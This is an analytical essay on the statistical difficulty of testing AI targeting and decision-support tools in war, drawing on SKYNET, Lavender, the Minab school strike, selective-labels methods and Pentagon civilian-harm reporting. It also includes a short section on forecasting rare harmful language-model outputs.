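Conservative Bayesian inference needs only part of a prior. In an early version, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) started from an expert's stated confidence in a claim about how often a system fails. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, extended the method to driverless cars. The assessor states a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. Among all the priors consistent with this statement, the method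 uses the one that makes the final conclusion weakest. For a clean test, that prior places the favourable belief exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the testers want to rule out. After n clean trials, the confidence that the failure rate is at most p is then at least

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

Suppose the goal is one failure in a million and the claim is at most one in 10,000. To reach 95% confidence, testers need:

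| Confidence in the goal before the test | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7,500 |
| 50% | 29,700 |
| 10% | 51,900 |

A justified belief that a system is safe can replace three-quarters of the testing, but a weak one makes the test longer. In Kalra and Paddock's driving example, the ordinary method requires 275 million miles. Zhao and colleagues get 69 million with 90% prior confidence that the car meets a goal of being 100 times safer than a human driver, and 476 million with 10%.

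This method requires evaluators to justify the 90%. For a car, engineers might point to a simple backup system that brings it safely to a stop, and verify that system by conventional means. A tool that recommends targets has no obvious equivalent. The method can also require a lot of testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths during testing, it required about 79 billion miles, more than ten times as many as the other methods Zhao and colleagues compared.

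They also worked out what happens when a car moves. Suppose it has driven 69 million miles in City A without a death, and the company wants to make the same claim about City B:

| Confidence that City B is no more dangerous | Further miles without a death needed in City B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

If the assessor is 99% confident that City B is no worse than City A, City B needs 19 million miles. City B can need even more than the 69 million miles that City A needed from scratch, because the assessor had a strong belief about safety in City A but believes only that City B is probably no worse. Without the same independent reasons for confidence in City B, the miles from City A can't make up the difference. An army moving a tool from one war to another would rarely have grounds for 99% confidence that the tool will do no worse.

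The records must also show what kind of error occurred. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that people who try to use failure logs cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions when the logs don't distinguish false alarms from missed dangers. For a targeting tool, a log of four errors in 50,000 uses is not much help if it omits how many involved marking a civilian vehicle as military.

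### Forecasting rare answers from language models

A language model can give a harmful answer so rarely that it never appears in testing but does appear once millions of people use the model. Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this risk without waiting for the answer to occur. For each test question, they estimate the probability that the model produces a particular kind of harmful output. Even when this probability is one in a million, they can compare it with the probabilities for other questions.

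They then look at the riskiest questions in the sample. A larger sample usually contains a worse worst question, and the researchers found that the increase follows a regular pattern. If p is the probability for the worst question, −ln p shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Here is an invented example in which the factor is 0.71:

| Questions | −ln p for the worst question | Chance of a harmful answer to it |
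|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 14.1 | 7 in 10 million |
| 10,000 | 10 | 5 in 100,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 5 | 7 in 1,000 |

Testers could measure the first three rows and forecast the last. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on behaviours including help with dangerous chemicals, and could predict risks for up to 1,000 times as many questions as they had sampled.

The method improves on the limit of 3/n because it uses information from answers that never went wrong. But it assumes that later questions come from the same source as the test questions and that the pattern continues. Staff officers planning an attack ask different questions from the people whose questions formed the sample, and an opponent who plants misleading text in the officers' reports may create a kind of question that the sample lacked. Testers must also be able to define and recognise the harmful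 output, which is easier for a poison recipe than for a plausible plan that rests on a wrong assumption about a village.

### SKYNET and 55 million phones

SKYNET was a US National Security Agency (NSA) program that searched Pakistani phone records for al-Qaeda couriers. The Intercept published leaked slides about it in 2015. The software scored each phone by how closely its use resembled that of known couriers' phones, based on patterns such as where the phone travelled, whom its owner called and how often the owner changed SIM cards.

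Grothoff and Porup (2016) report in Ars Technica's *The NSA's SKYNET program may be killing thousands of innocent people* that the agency knew of seven couriers. It trained the software on six of them and tested whether it could find the seventh among the phones of 100,000 randomly chosen people. The slides show that, at a threshold that missed half of the couriers, one version had a false-alarm rate of 0.18% and another, which was also trained on phones from intelligence reports, had a rate of 0.008%.

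Both rates look tiny, but the records covered about 55 million phones:

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 100,000 phones | False alarms among 55 million phones |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | 180 | 99,000 |
| 0.008% | 8 | 4,400 |

Suppose 100 of the phones belonged to couriers (an invented figure). The better version would flag 50 of them and 4,400 phones belonging to other people, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct. Even if a version had raised no false alarms among the 100,000 tested, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as three in 100,000, or about 1,650 false alarms among 55 million phones.

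The estimate of missed couriers is much weaker. If the software found four couriers out of seven, the 95% confidence interval for the share it finds runs from 18% to 90%. The seven may also have belonged to the same network and had the same habits, in which case they are weak evidence of how well the software would find couriers who worked differently. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Grothoff and Porup that there were too few known couriers to train and test the software properly.

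One slide shows a possible false alarm. It lists Ahmad Zaidan, then Al Jazeera's Islamabad bureau chief, as a high-scoring result and labels him a member of al-Qaeda, which he denied. A reporter who interviews militant leaders travels to the same places as a courier and may be just as careful with his phone, so more phone records would not tell the two apart.

Grothoff and Porup suggested that the program might have led to the deaths of thousands of innocent people. They could point to a 2014 remark by Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA and the CIA: "We kill people based on metadata." Robbins (2016) objected in The Guardian's *Has a rampaging AI algorithm really killed thousands in Pakistan?* that the slides contain no evidence of this. They describe work in progress on finding couriers, and an intelligence agency may prefer to follow a courier to his leaders rather than kill him.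 The Bureau of Investigative Journalism estimates that American drone strikes in Pakistan since 2004 killed about 2,500 to 4,000 people in total, so US forces can't have attacked everyone the program would have flagged, even in its better version.

Robbins's objection is convincing about the deaths, but it doesn't answer the statistical criticism. A list that is 1% correct could be very useful for choosing which phones an analyst should look at next, since choosing at random would find one courier in every 550,000 phones under the same assumption, but it would be indefensible as grounds for an attack. The public record does not establish which threshold the agency used, whether the software ever left the experimental stage, what other evidence analysts required, or whether anybody died because of a score. The agency could have learned a lot by investigating 200 flagged phones chosen at random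 and counting the couriers, but if it did so, it has not published the result.

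## Why tools are hard to check in armed conflict

Investigating 200 flagged phones would mean finding out who carried each one and what that person did. In a war, the people who know this may be hiding it, out of reach or dead. Some decisions also have no answer that everyone would accept.

### Opponents who hide and deceive

An opponent in armed conflict can adapt to a tool, whereas bacteria don't change the symptoms they cause in response to a sepsis alarm. An opponent who learns that a program finds vehicles by their outlines can cover its vehicles with nets, park them in barns or put out plywood copies. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's estimate that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of targets because the other side camouflages them. The estimate is not a published test, but a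 developer has little reason to understate how well such software works.

The share of vehicles a program finds can also fall without any change in the enemy's behaviour, because the easy ones go first. Suppose an army has 500 vehicles in the open and 500 under cover. Each week a program finds 90% of those in the open and 30% of those under cover, and the other side destroys every vehicle it finds (the figures are invented):

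| Week | In the open | Under cover | Found | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 600 | 60% |
| 2 | 50 | 350 | 150 | 38% |
| 3 | 5 | 245 | 78 | 31% |

The program finds each kind of vehicle exactly as well in the third week as in the first. A commander who used the first week's 60% to plan the third week would expect the program to find about twice as many vehicles as it does.

Deception can also spoil the records that testers use later. Suppose the program marks 80 real tanks and 40 decoys as tanks, and analysts accept all 120. The log will show every mark as correct, but the true positive predictive value is 67%. If the developers then retrain the program on the log, it will learn to mark decoys as tanks, and a new test scored against the same labels will count those marks as correct. Analysts can't correct the labels until somebody reaches the wrecks or gets information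 from another source.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

A strike often destroys the evidence of whether it was right. If a truck explodes a second time after a missile hits it, the cause may be ammunition or a tank of cooking gas. On 29 August 2021, an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, first cited secondary explosions as a sign that the car had carried explosives. It admitted the mistake on 17 September, after reporters had traced the driver, who worked for an American aid group. The strike is not known to have depended on AI, but a targeting tool that had recommended it would have been credited with a success for 19 days, and might still be if reporters had not investigated.

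Some of the facts needed to check a tool never exist. An army may attack a man because it expects him to fire rockets next week. If it kills him, nobody can observe what he would have done. If it leaves him alone and he fires no rockets, he may have been harmless or may have changed his plans. Hospitals can deal with a similar problem with a randomised trial, but an army cannot choose at random whom to kill.

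An army could choose at random when making smaller decisions, such as which buildings to watch. If software flags 500 buildings and the army has enough drones to watch 100 of them for another day, it could pick the 100 at random and count how many are what the software said they were. Nobody would die as a result, and the army would get a fair estimate of how often the flags are right, at least for facts that can be seen from a drone.

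### Cases that get checked are not typical

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) names another difficulty, with bail as its main example. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases him. Software that predicts who will fail to return can therefore be scored only on people whom judges released, and judges may have released them for reasons missing from the software's data, such as how they behaved in court.

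In war, the cases with known answers may be the easiest ones. Suppose a tool marks 1,000 buildings as weapons stores. For 700 of them there is plenty of other intelligence, and the tool is right about 95%. For the other 300 there is little, and it is right about 40%. Overall it is right about 785, or 79%. Investigators manage to check 200, but 180 of these come from the well-documented group, since good information is what makes checking possible:

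| | Buildings marked | Correct | Buildings checked | Correct among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of other intelligence | 700 | 665 | 180 | 171 |
| Little other intelligence | 300 | 120 | 20 | 8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 785 (79%) | 200 | 179 (90%) |

Checking 400 buildings in the same proportions would give the same 90% with a smaller margin of error, so the wrong figure would look more certain. If investigators knew which buildings belonged to each group, they could reweight the results, as in the desert and snow example, but often they do not know. Without any assumption about the 800 unchecked buildings, they can conclude only that the tool was right about between 18% and 98% of the total.

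Lakkaraju and colleagues partly solved the problem for bail decisions. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random, and one judge releases 90% of defendants while another releases 80%. Testers take the people the lenient judge released and exclude those the software rates riskiest, until 80% of that judge's defendants remain. They then compare how many of the remaining people failed to return to court with how many of those released by the stricter judge failed to return. They know whether each remaining person returned because the lenient judge released them all.

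To check a tool by comparing officers' decisions, an army would need officers who received similar cases at random and differed in how readily they attacked. It would also have to find out whether the trucks that the more cautious officers left alone were in fact targets, and armies rarely follow a truck once they have decided it is not one. Buildings and people that the tool never marked are even less likely to be checked, so its sensitivity may remain unknown however carefully investigators study the strikes.

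### Judgements without an agreed answer

Even complete information would not settle every question. The rule of proportionality prohibits attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule concerns what a commander could reasonably expect beforehand, so the number of deaths afterwards does not determine whether the decision was lawful. There is also no common unit for comparing the deaths of a family with the destruction of a rocket launcher.

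Suppose ten experienced military lawyers read the same file, and six of them would allow the attack. Testers could score a tool with "allow" as the right answer, but they would be measuring agreement with a narrow majority of one panel. Another country's lawyers might split the other way.

Some inputs to a proportionality decision can be tested. Software can estimate how many people are in a building at night or how far fragments will travel, and testers can compare these estimates with counts and measurements. Good results would support using the estimates, but they would not show that the tool can make the decision.

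### Lavender and the check that found 90%

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), a report for +972 Magazine, describes Israeli software that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The report is based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. They said the army relied almost completely on Lavender in the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, and that the software marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

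The Israeli army denied using artificial intelligence to incriminate people. It told Abraham that such software assists officers, and that an analyst must independently verify that each target is lawful. The officers' account does not necessarily mean there was no such rule. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male. The armed groups have no women members, so this check could catch a woman marked by mistake, but it could not distinguish a male fighter from a male nurse. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks.

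The officers also said that about two weeks into the war, army intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the Lavender software had marked, and judged that it had marked about 90% of them correctly. The army then approved its wide use. This is more testing than the public record shows for many military tools, and a random sample is the right way to begin.

The size of the sample is a minor weakness. If it contained 300 people, the standard error of a 90% result is

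√(0.90 × 0.10 / 300) = 0.017,

which gives a 95% margin of about 3 percentage points either way. Taken at face value, the result means that roughly 2,600 to 4,800 of the 37,000 people had no such affiliation. Checking 3,000 people would have reduced the margin to about one point, but it would not have answered any of the following doubts.

The result of the sample check depends on who counts as an "operative". An officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Hamas governed Gaza, so it employed police and rescue workers as well as fighters, and someone can be affiliated with Hamas without being a lawful target. If the people who checked the sample used the same broad label, they would have judged Lavender correct when it flagged a rescue worker.

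A sample also represents only the list it came from. Another officer said that the number of people marked kept changing with the army's threshold for counting someone as an operative. When the army lowered the threshold, the software began to mark police and civil defence staff. A check of the earlier list could not show how accurately the software had marked the people added later.

The population was also changing. The software drew on patterns of communication, which shift in a war as people lose their phones, pass them to relatives and flee. Abraham's sources described people who were marked because they were using a phone that had once belonged to a militant, which can happen without anyone trying to deceive the software.

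The next table compares these doubts. Apart from the 90% and the 37,000, all of its figures are invented, and each row takes one doubt alone:

| What might be wrong | Share of the 37,000 marked correctly | People marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Only chance, with a sample of 300 | 87% to 93% | 2,600 to 4,800 |
| One in ten phones has passed to somebody who is not a militant | 81% | 7,000 |
| The check covered 20,000 people, and a lower bar added 17,000 of whom 60% were militants | 76% | 8,800 |
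| One in five of the "operatives" confirmed by the check was a police officer or rescue worker | 72% | 10,400 |

These are illustrations, and the real losses could be smaller. But each is plausible and matters more than the sampling error a statistician would normally report.

The tool's use also changed. The check concerned affiliation, but the officers say the army used the answer to choose whom to bomb, often at home. Even a perfectly accurate list of militants would not show who else was in the building. Abraham's sources said that, in the early weeks, the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, a policy limit that no accuracy test could have produced.

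The army could have learned more from the results of its strikes. According to Abraham, it usually assesses a strike by finding out who died, for example from intercepted calls. His sources said that, to save time, it skipped this step for junior militants marked by the software but kept it for senior commanders. If so, the army had the best follow-up information on targets about whom it already had good intelligence, and almost none on the thousands of people for whom it relied most on the software.

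### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed, according to Egypt Independent.

The school building was once inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. The Washington Post (2026) examined satellite pictures that showed separate entrances by early 2016 and a play area by 2017. The school also had its own website. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that, according to a preliminary military inquiry, officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency.

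The Decoder's later article *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises reporting by the Los Angeles Times, explains how the data stayed out of date. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years late. Staff later reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

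If three reviewers each independently caught 80% of such errors, only one error in 125 would get past all three. More are likely to get through when the reviewers all read the same outdated entry, because they are likely to make the same mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* points out that reviewers would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared new pictures with old ones.

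A tool can inherit such an error while working exactly as its developers intended. Suppose one program ranks sites according to their database entries, and another examines recent pictures and notices a playground:

| Output for the site | Scored against the database | Scored against the site itself |
|---|---|---|
| "Naval facility" | Right | Wrong |
| "School" | Wrong | Right |

If testers use the database as ground truth, they will prefer the program that repeats the database's mistakes. Over thousands of trials, the program could match the database close to 100% of the time, and the clean-test formula would then give a very low limit on the rate at which they disagree. The rate at which the program recommends schools could be quite different. If 1% of the entries were out of date, a program that ranked them faultlessly would still put about ten wrong sites in a list of 1,000.

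How much AI contributed at Minab is less clear, although US forces were using Maven and Claude to generate targets in the campaign. In September, Bloomberg described an internal Pentagon investigation that blamed faulty intelligence, old imagery and heavy reliance on AI. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* summarises Bloomberg's report that some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and that the order for an overwhelming first assault left less time to settle the targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

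The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a different, earlier account from CNN, whose three sources said that the platform for developing targets did contain alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". Staff who expected a warning that never came would need better software or better training in what it does, whereas officials who ignored a warning would need more time or somebody with the power to stop them. The two accounts may concern different people or different parts of the system, but the public evidence does not settle whether they do.

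The reporting also does not show that an AI system decided to attack the school, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. It is unclear whether Central Command used an optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to Reuters' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. If that is right, an old database entry is only part of the explanation for the strike.

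The mission found reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime, because the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building and acted recklessly. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. Both statements could be true, since attackers can be reckless without intending to hit a school. A record that labelled the strike only as a "mistake" would not show whether the attackers were reckless.

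People could have made the same error without AI. The Decoder reports that some American target data in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old. The better argument against the software, made in Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), is that AI can amplify such failures even if it did not create the faulty intelligence. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and at that scale they could act on many old entries before anybody found the first mistake.

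The Pentagon's full report might answer some of these questions. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported in October that the report had been nearly complete for several months and that officials planned to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Draft defence bills from both chambers of Congress would force the report's release.

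### Records of civilian harm

The Minab strike drew attention from reporters, satellite analysts and the United Nations because so many children died in one place. A strike that wrongly killed two people on a country road would probably get no attention from any of them, so finding out how often a tool is wrong requires someone whose job is to record small cases too.

The Pentagon adopted a plan for this in August 2022, with 11 objectives and 133 actions. The DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, reported on 13 May that the department had not fully met any of the objectives by the end of September 2025. The department had made real progress until February 2025, when officials proposed cutting or abolishing much of the programme. The defense secretary had not announced a decision by April 2026, but parts of the department had already stopped work and lost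 or reassigned many of the staff.

One of the losses was a shared data platform meant to give every command the same form for reporting civilian harm and a single place to store the reports and the lessons from them. The Army had finished three of five preliminary releases, and the platform was on course for first use on 1 October 2025. The Army then stopped funding it, and it was not delivered. The old records were a poor substitute, because a 2021 audit had found that Central Command's casualty records might contain errors and omissions.

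Suppose US forces strike 3,000 targets and 60 of them, or 2%, are wrong (invented figures again). If investigators discover a third of the errors, the recorded error rate is 0.7%, or 20 wrong targets. If the department then cuts the staff who look for errors, and those who remain find only a tenth, the recorded rate falls to 0.2%, or six wrong targets. Comparing the two rates would suggest that targeting had become more than three times as accurate, although only the number of people looking for errors had changed.

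The plan also required the Joint Staff to standardise how operations and intelligence staff state their levels of certainty, but the inspector general judged that the Joint Staff's work might not meet the plan's intent. If "probable" means 60% to an analyst and 90% to the officer who approves a strike, nobody can check calibration, meaning whether things called probable turn out true as often as they should. A tool trained on such reports will reproduce the same inconsistency.

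Pentagon leaders dispute part of this. The under secretary for policy said the department was complying with the law and needed no new compliance plan, because it had appointed the required official and still had full-time staff at its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains commands and studies how to prevent harm. Wes Bryant, who used to lead harm assessments there, told The Intercept (2026) that the centre had become "a shell on paper". The inspector general agreed that having an office and some staff was not enough, and left the recommendation open.

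### Whether such tools can protect civilians

In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019), the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, accepts that decision-support tools could help people follow that law and reduce the danger to civilians by collecting and analysing more information. But it warns that relying too much on them could lead to worse decisions, and wants them to support human judgement without replacing it.

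The Intercept reported in July on a prototype assistant that uses the Civilian Protection Center's data to help staff there analyse where civilians are and what they depend on. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for such assessments by 97%. This is another measure of speed and does not show whether the assistant found the schools. Supporters of the tools can still point to the time saved, since a ten-hour assessment would take 18 minutes, which might decide whether a commander sees one at all before a strike.

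That question would be fairly easy to test. Testers could choose 500 buildings that changed from military to civilian use in the past ten years, in countries where someone can visit them, and mix them with 5,000 that did not change. They could count how many of the 500 an assistant flagged and how many needless warnings it gave. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that automatic comparison with public services such as Google Maps could flag suspicious entries. A source told Bloomberg that after Minab, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets.

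This use avoids much of the difficulty described so far. Most schools are not hidden, anyone can establish what a school is, and a wrong flag usually leads to a second look rather than a death. An opponent could register a barracks as a school, so a flag should prompt a check rather than automatic protection. The benefit also depends on people acting on the flags, which CNN's sources say did not happen before the Minab strike.

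The broader claim, that AI targeting reduces civilian deaths overall, is harder to support. It requires comparing similar strikes with and without the tool, and checking whether the number of strikes changed. A tool that halved the share of wrong targets but tripled the number of attacks would increase the number of wrong targets by half. The Pentagon has stopped compiling the records that could support such a comparison.

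### "Combat-proven"

Arms companies often advertise their products as "combat-proven". For some equipment, use in combat is good evidence that it works. A radio that worked through a winter of mud and jamming has passed a harder test than any laboratory would set, and its users would have known at once if it had failed. Combat also exposes software to real data feeds, tired staff and an enemy who is trying to win, which are hard to reproduce in exercises.

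A targeting tool can fail without its users noticing. Officers see that the software ran, that they approved the target and that the missile hit the coordinates. All of this was apparently true at Minab, so a tally of targets struck on the first day would have counted the school among more than 1,000 successes.

Even a fairly simple fact can be hard to establish in armed conflict. After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that Patriot had succeeded in more than 70% of its engagements with Scuds in Saudi Arabia and more than 40% in Israel. GAO concluded in *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) that only about 9% of engagements had the strongest kind of evidence that Patriot had destroyed the warhead. The data needed to determine whether the rest had succeeded or failed did not exist, even though the question was only whether one object had destroyed another, and no one had to judge who was a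 combatant.

Selection makes a targeting tool's record look better, because units that liked the tool keep using it and recommend it to others. The people best placed to report a wrong target may be dead, displaced or unwilling to talk to the army that attacked them. Somebody has to weigh civilian deaths against the military advantage of each strike, but the record usually gives only the attacker's own estimate of that advantage. By the time a company markets a tool as "combat-proven", the opponent has had months to learn what it misses, and a buyer on another continent will face a different opponent.

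Combat could still produce useful evidence if an army planned for it. Before the campaign, the army would define what counts as an error. It would then log every recommendation with the software version, including recommendations that officers rejected. People outside the targeting staff would investigate a random sample of cases, both attacked and not attacked, using sources that the tool did not use, such as residents' accounts and hospital records. They would be unable to resolve some cases and should report how many. If they resolved 150 of 200 cases and found 15 errors, the sample's error rate would be between 7.5% (if none of the unresolved cases were errors) and 32.5% (if all were), before allowing for sampling error. That range is wide, but it is more informative than the number of targets struck.
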